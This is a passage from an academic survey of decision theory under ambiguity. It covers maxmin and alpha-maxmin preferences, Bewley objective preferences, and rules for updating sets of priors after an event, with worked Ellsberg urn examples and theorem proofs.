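Their theorem applies to an objective preference that has a Bewley representation with a set of priors P, and to an event E that has positive probability under every prior in P. It assumes only that the subjective preference after E is complete, transitive, continuous and not indifferent among all acts. The two axioms then hold if and only if the subjective preference is maxmin over the Bayesian updates of all the priors in P.

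The proof uses the same kind of argument as before. Let x be a constant act that the agent finds as good as f after E, and let m be the lowest expected utility of f over the updated priors. The agent must have been sure beforehand that fEx was at least as good as x, since otherwise it would strictly prefer x to f after E. So the expected utility of f is at least u(x) under every updated prior, which means u(x) is at most m. If u(x) were below m, some constant act y would have a utility between the two. Then fEy would have a higher expected utility than y under every prior, so by intertemporal consistency the agent would weakly prefer f to y after E. Since it prefers y to x, it would strictly prefer f to x, which contradicts the choice of x. So u(x) = m.

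Pires reaches the same rule but assumes that the later preference is maxmin and that the agent ignores payoffs outside E, both of which Faro and Lefort derive. Their comparisons are otherwise very similar. A maxmin agent weakly prefers fEx to x exactly when the expected utility of fEx is at least as high as that of x under every prior, so for such an agent the new axioms add no requirement beyond C-dynamic consistency.

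The theorem adds a different reason for accepting reversals. No axiom links the agent's forced choice before the event to its forced choice after it. Faro and Lefort argue that an agent needs to be dynamically consistent only about what it can support with hard evidence, and that it applies the maxmin rule only because it has to choose something. This plausibly explains why the reversal in the urn involves no contradiction, but it doesn't make reversals less harmful. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's agent turns down free information because it foresees its own reversal, whether or not it could have proved its choices right.

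### Giving up comparisons to avoid regret

Bastianello and colleagues, whose work shares an author with Faro and Lefort's, take the opposite view. Gilboa and colleagues count a choice as subjectively rational if it would not embarrass the agent. Bastianello and colleagues reply that an agent should be embarrassed by a choice it will regret whatever it learns. They think of each prior as an expert. A policymaker follows the experts when they all agree and otherwise applies the precautionary principle, which Bastianello and colleagues identify with maxmin.

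One proposed solution is to revise the objective preference before completing it. The agent will learn which cell of a partition contains the true state, and its new objective preference must meet three conditions.

- The agent is sure of a comparison now only if it was sure of it originally.
- After learning any cell, it is still sure of every comparison that the original preference would have supported there.
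- It remains sure of its original comparisons between acts that pay the same throughout each cell.

The first condition means that the new set of priors contains P, because a larger set supports fewer comparisons. The second requires that updating each prior in the new set on a cell gives the same distribution as updating some member of P. The third requires each prior in the new set to give the cells the same probabilities as some member of P. Bastianello and colleagues prove that the largest set meeting these requirements is the smallest rectangular set containing P.

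By their main theorem, the agent has this set exactly when its new preference is the most incomplete one that meets the conditions. The incompleteness requirement is essential because P itself meets all three conditions without being rectangular. Applying default to certainty to the new preference then gives a maxmin agent that carries out its plans.

The revision can make the agent's forced choices inconsistent with its original objective preference. Suppose the agent in Ellsberg's example will hear whether the ball is yellow. With the enlarged set, it prefers a bet on red to one on black-or-yellow, although it was sure at the start that black-or-yellow was twice as likely to win.

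Bastianello and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A new virus may be deadly, a false alarm or a seasonal flu, and every expert gives "deadly" a probability of exactly 1/3. The government will be popular only if it locks down and the virus is deadly, or stays open and the virus is not deadly. All the experts favour staying open, which gives it a 2/3 chance of being popular, compared with 1/3 for a lockdown. But the government will soon learn whether the virus is the flu, and if it is not, a lockdown is better in the worst case. With the enlarged set, the lowest probability of being popular is about 0.12 with a lockdown and 0.04 without one, so the government locks down at once, against the advice of all the experts.

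A single prior from P would avoid both problems. It agrees with everything the agent was sure of, and Bayes' rule keeps the agent's choices consistent over time. Bastianello and colleagues mention this option but prefer several opinions when there is no objective way to pick the best expert. For the announcement about yellow, any rectangular set that gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 has only one member. A maxmin agent that keeps several priors must therefore accept either reversals or choices that contradict what it was sure of.

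### Can anyone observe the partial ranking?

An agent that has to choose always chooses something, so an observer cannot tell directly whether a choice reflects a firm judgement.

If the agent is maxmin and satisfies caution, its forced choices are enough in principle to recover the partial ranking it is sure of. Gilboa and colleagues note that for a maxmin preference, the comparisons that no mixing can reverse are exactly those on which all its priors agree. But if an agent completed its ranking by settling on one prior, no mixing would reverse any of its choices, even between options it was unsure how to rank. Li (2026), in *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk*, builds on consistency and caution to study how researchers should judge estimators in large samples. That paper also starts from a single ranking, the researcher's ranking of procedures, and recovers from it the other preferences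 it needs, including conditional ones.

Experimenters have instead looked for behaviour that reveals hesitation. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount at a small cost. Many did, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are significantly incomplete. Frick and colleagues suggest that the same method could reveal an objective preference, since an agent would not pay for the option to revise a choice it was sure of. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the inference works only if hesitation and a taste for flexibility go together. The experiment also poses a difficulty for the two-preference model, because its lotteries had known odds and so correspond to constant acts, which the model assumes the agent can always compare.

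In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, subjects made 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, where drawing their chosen colour paid €15. One urn's composition was unknown, while the other's was known and changed by five balls from one choice to the next. Subjects could also say they were indifferent and let a fair random device decide. Someone with a complete preference of a standard kind should do this at most once, when the two urns are equally good. About half the subjects did it repeatedly. In a second experiment, which offered a sure payment in place of the unknown urn, hardly anyone did, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

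These results are evidence of gaps in people's rankings, but not of caution. Suppose the known urn wins with probability c, and the unknown urn wins with probability m in the worst case. A maxmin agent values the random device at the average of c and m, so it prefers the known urn to the device if c is above m, and the unknown urn if c is below m. It would therefore use the device at most once, like any other agent with a complete preference that satisfies certainty independence. People whose preferences violate certainty independence might use the device repeatedly because they like to randomise. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed a further task to distinguish them from people with incomplete preferences.

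The two explanations may be hard to separate in practice. *Difficult Decisions* describes a mechanism that sets limits on what very general classes of complete preferences can explain. Choices that did not fit subjective expected utility usually fell outside these limits too, and the subjects who made them tended to randomise deliberately.

A test of Faro and Lefort's axioms would need data from both before and after an event. With the urn, an experimenter could offer a choice between two options. One is a bet on red that also gives a known 1/2 chance of the prize if the ball is yellow. The other gives the same 1/2 chance whatever the colour. A subject who pays to be able to revise this choice is presumably not sure that the bet is at least as good as the 1/2 chance. After hearing "not yellow", that subject should choose a known 1/2 chance over a bet on red.

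## Can an alpha-maxmin preference be updated from choices alone?

An alpha-maxmin agent's choices usually fit many pairs of alpha and P, so applying Bayes' rule to every prior in P can produce different rankings after an event, depending on the pair. C-dynamic consistency avoids this problem because it refers only to rankings of acts. It yields exactly one ranking after the event, which usually differs from the one produced by updating P and leaving alpha unchanged.

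### Why choices do not reveal alpha and P

Let m be the lowest expected utility of an act f over P, and M the highest. The alpha-maxmin value of f is then

V(f) = (m + M)/2 − (2 × alpha − 1) × (M − m)/2.

The agent values an act at the midpoint of its range of expected utilities, minus a penalty for ambiguity, which becomes a bonus if alpha is below 1/2. An observer can find both terms by also eliciting the agent's value for the act with the opposite utilities, which has the opposite midpoint and the same penalty. But the penalty is the product of the agent's attitude to ambiguity and the width of the range, so an agent with a large set of priors and a mild dislike of ambiguity can have the same penalties as one with a small set and a strong dislike.

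Siniscalchi showed in 2006 that some maxmin preferences also have alpha-maxmin representations with larger sets. Frick and colleagues extend this to a full account of which pairs give the same ranking. For a number γ of at least 1, they define the γ-expansion of P as the set of all

γ × p + (1 − γ) × q, with p and q in P.

Expanding a set of priors P by a factor γ ≥ 1 gives the distributions γp + (1 − γ)q for p and q in P, each of which lies on the line from q to p, at p or beyond it. Expansion keeps the midpoint of each act's range of expected utilities and multiplies the width by 2γ − 1. Two alpha-maxmin representations with alpha above 1/2 and more than one prior give the same ranking exactly when their utility functions agree, up to the choice of zero and unit, and the set with the lower alpha is the expansion of the other that offsets the difference in alpha. When alpha is below 1/2,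 the larger set goes with the higher alpha. We can therefore infer from choices which side of 1/2 alpha lies on, and only one P fits each possible alpha.

In Ellsberg's urn, an agent with alpha = 3/4 who considers every composition possible makes the same choices as a maxmin agent who considers only 15 to 45 black balls possible. Both value a bet on black at 1/6 and a bet on red-or-yellow at 1/2. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices made before the draw whether the agent has ruled out half of the compositions.

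Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proves that the values of alpha that fit a given ranking form a closed interval. If these values differ from 1/2, the largest corresponding set of priors always contains one that gives some event probability zero. In the urn example, the largest set contains all compositions, because it includes an urn with no black balls and expanding it further would require negative probabilities. The interval therefore runs from 3/4 to 1.

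Some alpha-maxmin preferences cannot be rewritten as maxmin preferences, where alpha is 1, by changing the set of priors. Suppose an agent puts weight alpha = 3/4 on the worst case and knows nothing about the probabilities of three colours. The agent values a bet that pays 1 on any one colour at 1/4, but an even mixture of two such bets at only 1/8. Uncertainty aversion requires the mixture to be worth at least 1/4, so this ranking has no maxmin representation.

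When alpha is 1/2, the penalty is zero for sets of any size, and choices reveal only the midpoints. In Ellsberg's urn, these are the expected utilities for an urn with 30 balls of each colour. The agent therefore ranks all acts like an expected-utility maximiser who is certain of that composition. An agent with the same alpha would rank them the same way if it knew that the urn held exactly 30 black balls but was unsure how many of the other 60 were red. Frick and colleagues use a similar pair of sets, neither of which contains the other, to show that a weight of 1/2 allows more representations than any other weight.

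### One ranking, several updates

Frick and colleagues use a three-state example to show how this affects prior-by-prior updating. States 2 and 3 are equally likely under every prior, and the agent considers a bet that pays 1 in state 1. The table gives two representations from their example and adds the one with the lowest possible alpha. All three produce the same ranking before the agent learns the event {1, 2}.

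| Alpha | Probability of state 1 before | Probability of state 1 after | Value of the bet after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 2/7 to 10/11 | 34/77 |
| 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 4/5 | 1/2 |

After the event, an agent with alpha = 3/4 is indifferent between the bet and a constant act worth 34/77, while an agent with alpha = 1 strictly prefers the bet. (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in their *Supplement to "Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences"*, repeat the example but print this last preference the wrong way round.)

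The results differ because Bayes' rule divides each prior by the probability it assigns to the event. If the priors disagree about that probability, updating stretches some parts of the set more than others, and the larger updated set is no longer the right expansion of the smaller one. If the priors agree, the results match. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, every prior assigns the same probability to "not red", and after that event both the agent with alpha = 3/4 and the equivalent maxmin agent value a bet on black at 1/4.

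After learning that the ball is not yellow, an alpha-maxmin agent with alpha = 3/4 who updates every composition values a bet on red the same as a known 1/2 chance of the prize. A maxmin agent who updates only the compositions with 15 to 45 black balls values it the same as a 2/5 chance. Only the maxmin agent would therefore trade the bet for a known 0.45 chance of the prize.

When alpha is 1/2, two agents who made identical choices before the announcement can prefer to bet on different colours after it. If one agent knows that 30 balls are red, a bet on red is worth 2/3 to her after "not yellow" and a bet on black is worth 1/3. If the other knows instead that 30 balls are black, her values are reversed.

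Maximum likelihood updating has the same defect. With alpha = 3/4 and every composition possible, it keeps only the urn with 60 black balls, and a bet on black is then worth 2/3. Starting from the equivalent maxmin set, it keeps the urn with 45 black balls, and the bet is worth 3/5. An analyst could adopt a convention, such as always using the largest set that fits the agent's choices, but those choices would give no reason to prefer it to another convention.

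### Do better axioms for the first ranking help?

One way to identify P is to require it to equal the set that Ghirardato and colleagues derive from the comparisons between acts that do not reverse however both acts are mixed with a third. But Eichberger and colleagues showed that, with finitely many states, only maxmin and maxmax preferences satisfy the axioms for alpha-maxmin preferences that meet this requirement.

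The two sets usually differ because an alpha-maxmin agent evaluates each act with a mixture of two priors, and mixtures are less extreme than the priors that go into them. Suppose an agent with alpha = 1/2 considers every distribution over three states possible. It values each act at the average of its lowest and highest payoffs, as if the worst and best states each had probability 1/2. The derived set contains only (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and their averages, so it is much smaller than P. But a preference can satisfy the axioms when the state space is infinite, and Eichberger and colleagues give an example in which the states are the numbers from 0 to 1.

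Hartmann takes a different approach, using complementary acts, whose even mixture gives the same utility in every state. If we set that utility to zero, the complement f′ of an act f has the opposite utilities. The lowest expected utility of f is then

m = [alpha × V(f) + (1 − alpha) × V(f′)] / (2 × alpha − 1).

For a given alpha, this formula turns the agent's values into those of a maxmin agent with the same P, whom Hartmann calls the "pessimistic twin". The original preference is alpha-maxmin exactly when the twin's preference satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Hartmann states this requirement as conditions on the agent's own choices by replacing each act with a constant act that the agent finds equally good and mixing these constant acts.

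For alpha between 1/2 and 1, one of the new axioms strengthens monotonicity and the other weakens uncertainty aversion. As alpha falls towards 1/2, the first axiom becomes more demanding and the second less demanding, which is why the possible values form an interval. For example, the agent with alpha = 3/4 in Ellsberg's urn values a bet on black at 1/6 and the opposite act at −1/2. Representing the same choices with alpha = 0.7 would require the bet on black to have a worst-case expected value of −1/12. But the bet never pays less than zero, so this representation would violate monotonicity.

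*Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (Hartmann, 2023), the journal version of this work, presents the result as the first characterisation in Anscombe and Aumann's framework for every alpha except 1/2. At 1/2 the formula divides by zero, and the corresponding axioms are still necessary but not sufficient. For example, an agent that values every act over three states at its middle payoff satisfies the axioms, yet it values a bet on any single state at 0. Representing this agent with alpha = 1/2 would require every prior to give every state probability zero, which is impossible.

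These axioms fix alpha in advance, so they give an analyst a unique P to update, but the value of alpha does not come from the agent's choices. Hartmann notes that one could instead require the axioms to hold for some alpha, but considers this less compelling because P would no longer be unique and the axioms would be hard to test.

Other authors recover the parameters by assuming richer data. In Hill's *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019), an act can give a set of lotteries in each state, and the agent's attitude to these sets helps to identify alpha. *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) starts from the separate preferences of two selves and combines them into alpha-maxmin. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) studies an incomplete preference that ranks one act above another only when the first does better in both the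 best and the worst case. Every alpha-maxmin agent with the same sets of priors agrees with those comparisons. Frick and colleagues add an objective preference, which determines P directly.

### The one update that C-dynamic consistency allows

An observer who has only the ranking of acts can still apply C-dynamic consistency, by solving the same kind of equation as for a maxmin agent. In Ellsberg's urn with every composition possible, the value x of a bet on red after "not yellow" satisfies

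x = 1/3 + (1 − alpha) × 2x/3,

so x = 1/(1 + 2 × alpha). The same method gives 2 × (1 − alpha)/(3 − 2 × alpha) for a bet on black. The table compares these values with those from updating every prior and keeping alpha fixed.

| Alpha | Red, C-dynamic consistency | Black, C-dynamic consistency | Red, updating P | Black, updating P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
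| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The two methods agree only for pure maxmin and pure maxmax. With alpha = 3/4, C-dynamic consistency gives the same values that the equivalent maxmin agent gets from updating its smaller set, because the two agents have the same ranking before the event and the axiom allows only one ranking after it.

The row for alpha = 1/2 is the strongest evidence against updating P and keeping alpha fixed. Before the announcement, this agent chooses exactly like someone certain that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour. After "not yellow", Bayes' rule would give red a probability of 1/2, but the agent acts as if it were 2/3. This reverses some of its choices. Before the announcement, it prefers a known 0.6 chance of the prize whatever the colour to a bet that gives the prize on red, a known 0.6 chance of it on yellow,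 and nothing on black. After "not yellow", it prefers the bet.

The general result uses the dual-self representation of Chandrasekher and colleagues, in which Optimism picks a set of priors from a collection and Pessimism then picks a prior from that set. An observer can construct a suitable collection from the ranking alone by taking, for each act g, the set of all priors under which g has an expected utility of at least V(g). Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, extends the representation to infinitely many states.

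The updating theorem applies to any preference of this form. Let y be a constant act. The agent weakly prefers fEy to y beforehand exactly when Optimism can choose a set Q such that every p in Q satisfies

sum over states s in E of p(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ p(E) × u(y).

Priors that give E probability zero always satisfy this condition. For the others, dividing both sides by p(E) gives EU(f, p given E) ≥ u(y). So the agent weakly prefers fEy to y beforehand exactly when the updated collection gives f a value of at least u(y). C-dynamic consistency requires the agent to weakly prefer f to y after E in exactly these cases. Comparisons with constant acts then determine the whole ranking, as long as the conditional preference is complete, transitive and continuous, and at least one prior in every set gives E positive probability.

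In the dual-self form of alpha-maxmin, Optimism chooses a prior q from P, Pessimism chooses a prior p, and the agent uses the average alpha × p + (1 − alpha) × q. C-dynamic consistency requires the agent to average first and then apply Bayes' rule. Updating P and keeping alpha fixed reverses the order. If we average first, the update of p receives the weight

alpha × p(E) / [alpha × p(E) + (1 − alpha) × q(E)],

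instead of alpha. A prior that made the event unlikely therefore counts for less.

For a bet on red with alpha = 1/2, the worst composition after "not yellow" has no yellow balls and gives red a probability of 1/3. The best has 60 yellow balls and makes red certain. Updating first and then averaging gives 2/3. But the announcement was three times as likely under the worst composition as under the best, so averaging first and then updating gives them weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and the bet is worth 1/2.

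An agent with mixed attitudes thus takes likelihood into account, even though the same axiom makes a maxmin agent ignore it. This partly answers the complaint that prior-by-prior updating treats priors that predicted the event poorly the same as those that predicted it well, although the effect disappears when alpha is 0 or 1.

The later preference need not be alpha-maxmin over the updated priors. With alpha = 3/4 in the urn, the later preference is still alpha-maxmin with the same alpha if the probability of red ranges from 4/15 to 4/5, but the possible compositions give a range from 1/3 to 1. The set that keeps alpha fixed includes probabilities of red that no composition could produce and excludes some that are possible. A modeller who thinks of P as the agent's information may reasonably object to this. The objection is weaker if P only summarises choices, since other sets would summarise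 them equally well.

### Complete ignorance and a single belief

In the supplement, Chandrasekher and colleagues apply the axiom to the earlier agent, which has alpha = 1/2 and considers every distribution over three states possible. Once the agent learns that the state is 1 or 2, the value x of an act must be the average of the lowest and highest of its utility in state 1, its utility in state 2, and x itself. Since x lies between the two utilities, it is their average. The agent began in complete ignorance but now behaves as if it had a single belief, which gives probability 1/2 to each remaining state.

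With only two states left, averaging the worst and best payoffs is the same as giving the states equal probability, so the agent appears to hold a precise belief even though nothing in the news justifies one. If three of the four states had remained, the agent's choices would still have shown ambiguity. Updating P and keeping alpha fixed gives the same ranking here. Under complete ignorance, the two methods agree for every alpha, because the value after E is always alpha times the lowest payoff in E plus (1 − alpha) times the highest.

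The example does rule out updating the derived set of Ghirardato and colleagues. Conditioning every prior in that set on {1, 2} gives all distributions over the two states, but the ranking that satisfies the axiom uses only one.

Ghirardato and colleagues attach to each act a weight on the worst case. Keeping that weight while updating the derived set causes worse problems. Suppose f has utilities 1, 1/2 and 0 in the three states, and g has utilities 1, 0 and 0. The rule violates monotonicity because, after {1, 2}, f is worth 3/4 and g is worth 1, although g is never better than f. It also violates consequentialism because raising f's utility in state 3 from 0 to 1/2 would raise its value after the event from 3/4 to 1, even though state 3 can no longer occur.

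### When does the agent carry out its plans?

A maxmin agent needs a rectangular set of priors to be fully dynamically consistent with respect to a fixed partition. Chandrasekher and colleagues generalise this condition from sets to collections of sets. A rectangular collection is built from one collection for the probabilities of the cells and a separate collection for each cell, and it contains every set that can be formed by taking one set from each. Optimism and Pessimism can then each choose independently at each stage.

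They prove that the agent is dynamically consistent for the partition if and only if some rectangular collection represents its preference beforehand and the updated collections represent its preferences afterwards. The theorem assumes that improving a constant payoff on any cell always makes an act better. A collection of rectangular sets is itself rectangular only if it also contains all their combinations.

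A rectangular P does not give an alpha-maxmin agent such a collection. Beissner, Lin and Riedel (2017) show this in *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* with an example in which a quantity moves up or down twice. At each step, independently of what happened before, the probability of a move up can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. Act X pays 8 after up then down, 4 after down then up, and nothing otherwise. Act Y pays 4.1 if the first move is up and 2.2 if it is down. Utility equals the payoff, and alpha is 1/2.

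| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| After a move up | 4 | 4.1 |
| After a move down | 2 | 2.2 |

The agent prefers X at the start but knows that it will prefer Y after either move. The best case for X at the start combines a high probability of going up with favourable conditions afterwards, and the worst case combines a low probability with unfavourable ones. X is worth 3 more after going up than after going down in the best case, but only 1 more in the worst, so the probability of going up is high when going up matters most. Averaging the best and worst cases gives X a value of 3.25. If the agent instead averages after each move, X is worth 4 after going up and 2 after going down, and averaging again at the start gives only 3.

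A rectangular P is not necessary for consistency either. In Ellsberg's example, the agent's P is not rectangular for an announcement about yellow, but with alpha = 1/2 the agent has the same ranking as someone with a single prior. If the agent follows C-dynamic consistency, it updates that prior by Bayes' rule and carries out all its plans.

Beissner and colleagues propose that the agent apply the alpha-maxmin formula one step at a time, working backwards from the end. X is then worth 3 at the start, and the agent prefers Y throughout. In the dual-self model, Optimism and Pessimism choose again at each step, which gives a rectangular collection. The agent's preferences are now consistent, but they no longer have the simple alpha-maxmin form over P, which requires one fixed weight on the worst complete scenario. The values at the start correspond to a weight of 9/16 for X and 1/2 for Y.

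They also study a continuous-time version, in which a quantity fluctuates randomly around an unknown trend. If the trend can lie anywhere between −κ and κ and alpha is above 1/2, the step-by-step agent has the same preferences as a maxmin agent with the narrower range from −(2 × alpha − 1) × κ to (2 × alpha − 1) × κ. Choices therefore still cannot separate alpha from the size of the range. But here the two agents also keep the same preferences at every later time, because each applies its formula afresh to the next small step instead of updating a set of complete scenarios.

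## Which axioms give an alpha-maxmin preference after an event?

An alpha-maxmin agent's set of priors can be identified from the comparisons it is sure of, but not from its forced choices. Frick and colleagues therefore describe the agent by two rankings. Its objective preference, which covers the comparisons it is sure of, has a Bewley representation with a set of priors P. Its subjective preference, which covers its forced choices, is alpha-maxmin with the same utility function and P. The rule "update every prior in P" is then well defined, and axioms can characterize when the agent's forced choices after an event follow it.

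### Security and potential

Under Gilboa and colleagues' caution axiom, an agent in doubt always chooses a constant act, which rules out optimism. Frick and colleagues replace caution with a condition that uses two ways of comparing acts, both taken from Igor Kopylov's work on agents that put off choices.

- f is more secure than g if f is objectively at least as good as every constant act that g is objectively at least as good as.
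- f has more potential than g if every constant act that is objectively at least as good as f is also objectively at least as good as g.

The agent is sure that f is at least as good as a constant act x exactly when f's lowest expected utility over P is at least u(x). So "f is more secure than g" means that f's lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's. Similarly, the agent is sure that x is at least as good as f exactly when u(x) is at least f's highest expected utility over P. So "f has more potential than g" means that f's highest expected utility is at least as high as g's.

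Security-potential dominance requires an agent that must choose between f and g to weakly prefer f if f is more secure and has more potential than g.

In Ellsberg's urn, the expected utility of a bet on red-or-yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of a bet on black from 0 to 2/3. The agent is not sure which is better, because black is twice as likely to win if the urn holds 60 black balls. But the axiom requires the agent to choose red-or-yellow, because it has the better worst case and the better best case. The axiom does not rank red against black before the draw, since red has the better worst case but black has the better best case.

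Security-potential dominance implies consistency, because an act that does at least as well under every prior also has at least as good a worst case and best case. It also rules out any influence on forced choices other than these two cases. Suppose the agent considers every composition possible, but in forced choices it applies maxmin only to urns with 18 to 33 black balls. It then values a bet on black at 0.2 and a bet on yellow at 0.3. These values agree with every preference it is sure of, but security-potential dominance requires indifference between the bets, because the probability of winning each one ranges from 0 to 2/3 over P.

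This can be a drawback. If the agent considers every distribution over the colours possible, the axiom makes it indifferent between a bet on one colour and a bet on two, as the alpha-maxmin formula did in the earlier ten-colour example. A critic who finds this absurd must reject either the formula or the claim that anyone's P is that large.

### Why one weight fits every act

Frick and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the objective preference has a Bewley representation with a set P and that the subjective preference is invariant biseparable. Security-potential dominance then holds if and only if, for some alpha from 0 to 1, the subjective preference is alpha-maxmin with the same utility function and P. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and P is unique. Alpha is also unique unless P has only one member, in which case the agent maximises expected utility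 and every alpha represents the same preference.

The proof uses a lemma about value functions. Let I be the agent's value for a list of utilities, one for each state, and let m and M be the lowest and highest expected utility of the same list. None of the three falls when utilities rise. Adding a constant to every utility adds that constant to all three, and multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies all three by that number.

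- If two acts have the same m and the same M, each is at least as secure as the other and has at least as much potential. The agent must be indifferent between them, so I depends only on the pair (m, M).
- If m = M for some act, a constant act with utility m has the same pair. So I = m, and any weight gives the right answer.
- If m is below M, subtract M from every utility in the list and divide by M − m. The new list has lowest value −1 and highest value 0, whichever act we started from. By the first step, all these new lists have the same value. Call it −alpha. Undoing the subtraction and division gives I = M − alpha × (M − m), which is alpha × m + (1 − alpha) × M.
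- A constant act with utility 0 dominates a list with the pair (−1, 0), and that list dominates a constant act with utility −1. So −alpha lies between −1 and 0, and alpha lies between 0 and 1.

The third step is why the weight cannot vary. In Ghirardato and colleagues' model, the weight can differ from act to act because two acts with the same range may have different values. Here, acts with the same range must have the same value, and all acts with ambiguous values have the same range after shifting and rescaling. For example, if the agent values a bet on black at 1/6, alpha must be 3/4, which fixes the agent's value for every other act.

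The step also depends on certainty independence, which allows the shifting and rescaling. Without it, the value could be any increasing function of the worst and best cases. Frick and colleagues note that Grant, Rich and Stecher (2021) combine an equivalent dominance condition with weaker assumptions about forced choices to obtain a more general rule of this kind.

Maxmin follows from a stronger axiom, which requires the agent to weakly prefer f to g whenever f is at least as secure, regardless of potential. If an act's lowest expected utility m is below its highest, M, a constant act with utility m is just as secure, so the agent must weakly prefer the constant act. But the uncertain act is worth alpha × m + (1 − alpha) × M, which exceeds m unless alpha is 1. Given the other assumptions, this axiom is equivalent to Gilboa and colleagues' caution and consistency together. The corresponding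 axiom for potential gives maxmax.

The theorem also avoids the difficulty that Eichberger and colleagues found in requiring P to equal the set derived from comparisons that no mixing can reverse, because it takes P from the objective preference and the derived set can be smaller than P. For example, with alpha = 3/4 and every composition of the urn possible, the derived set contains only the urns with 15 to 45 black balls. The agent prefers a bet on black to a known 0.1 chance of the prize, and no mixing reverses that preference, but the agent is not sure of it because the urn may hold no black balls.

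Once P is known, we can compare the attitudes of agents who have different information. The maxmin agent that makes the same forced choices as this agent with alpha = 3/4 sees a bet on black as ranging from 1/6 to 1/2, and values it at 1/6. For the agent with alpha = 3/4, an even mixture of that bet with a known 1/3 chance has the same range, but this agent values the mixture at 1/4. Frick and colleagues call one agent more security oriented than another if it favors constant acts over acts with the same range at least as strongly as the other does. They prove that, for two agents with the same utility function and several priors each, this is equivalent to having at least as high an alpha.

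### The axiom across time

After an event E, the agent should compare acts by their worst and best cases inside E. Frick and colleagues state this in terms of the ex ante objective preference and, following Pires, put the constant act outside E.

- f is more secure than g at E if, for every constant act x, whenever gEx is objectively at least as good as x, so is fEx.
- f has more potential than g at E if, for every constant act x, whenever x is objectively at least as good as fEx, it is also objectively at least as good as gEx.

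Intertemporal security-potential dominance requires the agent to weakly prefer f to g after E if, at E, f is more secure than g and has more potential than g.

As in the argument for Pires's axiom, a prior that gives E positive probability ranks fEx against x just as its Bayesian update ranks f against x. Suppose every prior gives E positive probability. Then the agent is sure beforehand that fEx is at least as good as x exactly when the lowest expected utility of f over the updated priors is at least u(x), and sure that x is at least as good as fEx exactly when the highest is at most u(x). The two conditions therefore compare the lowest and highest expected utilities of f and g over the updated priors.

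In the second theorem, the agent's ex ante preferences have the joint representation with P. The conditional subjective preference is then invariant biseparable and satisfies the intertemporal axiom if and only if it is alpha-maxmin with some weight alpha(E) from 0 to 1, the original utility function and the Bayesian updates of all the priors in P. The weight is unique unless all the priors have the same update. The proof applies the same lemma to the worst and best cases over the updated set.

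Consequentialism follows from the axioms. If f and g agree inside E, then fEx and gEx are the same act for every x, so f and g dominate each other and the agent is indifferent between them after E.

As in Faro and Lefort's theorem for maxmin, the agent's forced choices before the event do not appear in the axiom, so alpha(E) may differ from the ex ante alpha. Frick and colleagues see this as an advantage because an agent's attitude to ambiguity might depend on what it learns. For instance, the agent could react differently to a surprising event than to one it had expected.

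### Red against black after "not yellow"

In the urn, a bet on red ranges from 1/3 to 1 after "not yellow", and a bet on black from 0 to 2/3. Red now dominates on both counts, so the agent must bet on red. The difference in value is

alpha(E) × (1/3 − 0) + [1 − alpha(E)] × (1 − 2/3) = 1/3,

whatever the weight. With only two colours left, the best case for one bet is the worst case for the other. The two ranges are therefore equally wide, and the agent's attitude to ambiguity lowers or raises both values by the same amount.

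An agent with alpha below 1/2 bets on black before the announcement and on red after it. An agent with alpha above 1/2 prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow before the announcement and reverses that preference afterward.

An experimenter could check this prediction with four questions. In the first two, each bet also pays a known 1/4 chance of the prize on yellow. The agent should be sure that the bet on red is at least as good as a known 1/4 chance, but not sure of this for the bet on black. In the last two, yellow pays a known 0.8 chance instead. The agent should be sure that a known 0.8 chance is at least as good as the bet on black, but not sure of this for the bet on red. These answers are enough to establish that red dominates black at "not yellow", so an agent that gives them and then strictly prefers black after the announcement violates the axiom.

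The theorem answers only part of the preceding section's objection to updating P. An agent with alpha = 1/2 and an agent certain that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour have different objective preferences, because only the certain agent is sure that a bet on black is as good as a known 1/3 chance. So it is no longer arbitrary that they choose differently after the event. But the agent with alpha = 1/2 still abandons some of its earlier choices. Changing the weight to alpha(E) cannot prevent this, because red and black would have to be equally good, as they are under Bayes' rule, and every alpha(E) puts red ahead by 1/3.

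### Keeping the weight fixed

To make alpha(E) equal alpha, Frick and colleagues apply the idea of security orientation to one agent at two times. Suppose an act f has the same worst and best cases before the event as an act g has after it. In terms of choices, this means that for every constant act x, the agent is sure beforehand that f is at least as good as x exactly when it is sure beforehand that gEx is at least as good as x, and likewise with the comparisons reversed. Frick and colleagues add the condition that the agent prefers a constant act to f before the event exactly when it prefers that constant act to g after it.

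In the urn, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 both before and after learning "not yellow", so the value of a bet on black must not change. The probability of red-or-yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1 beforehand, and the probability of red has the same range afterwards, so the value of a bet on red afterwards must equal the value of a bet on red-or-yellow beforehand.

Update rules for Choquet expected utility, by contrast, each dictate a weight. We can compare them for the earlier kind of agent that trusts one prior r but leaves some weight, d, for any other distribution. An act f is then worth

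(1 − d) × EU(f, r) + d × [alpha × worst payoff + (1 − alpha) × best payoff].

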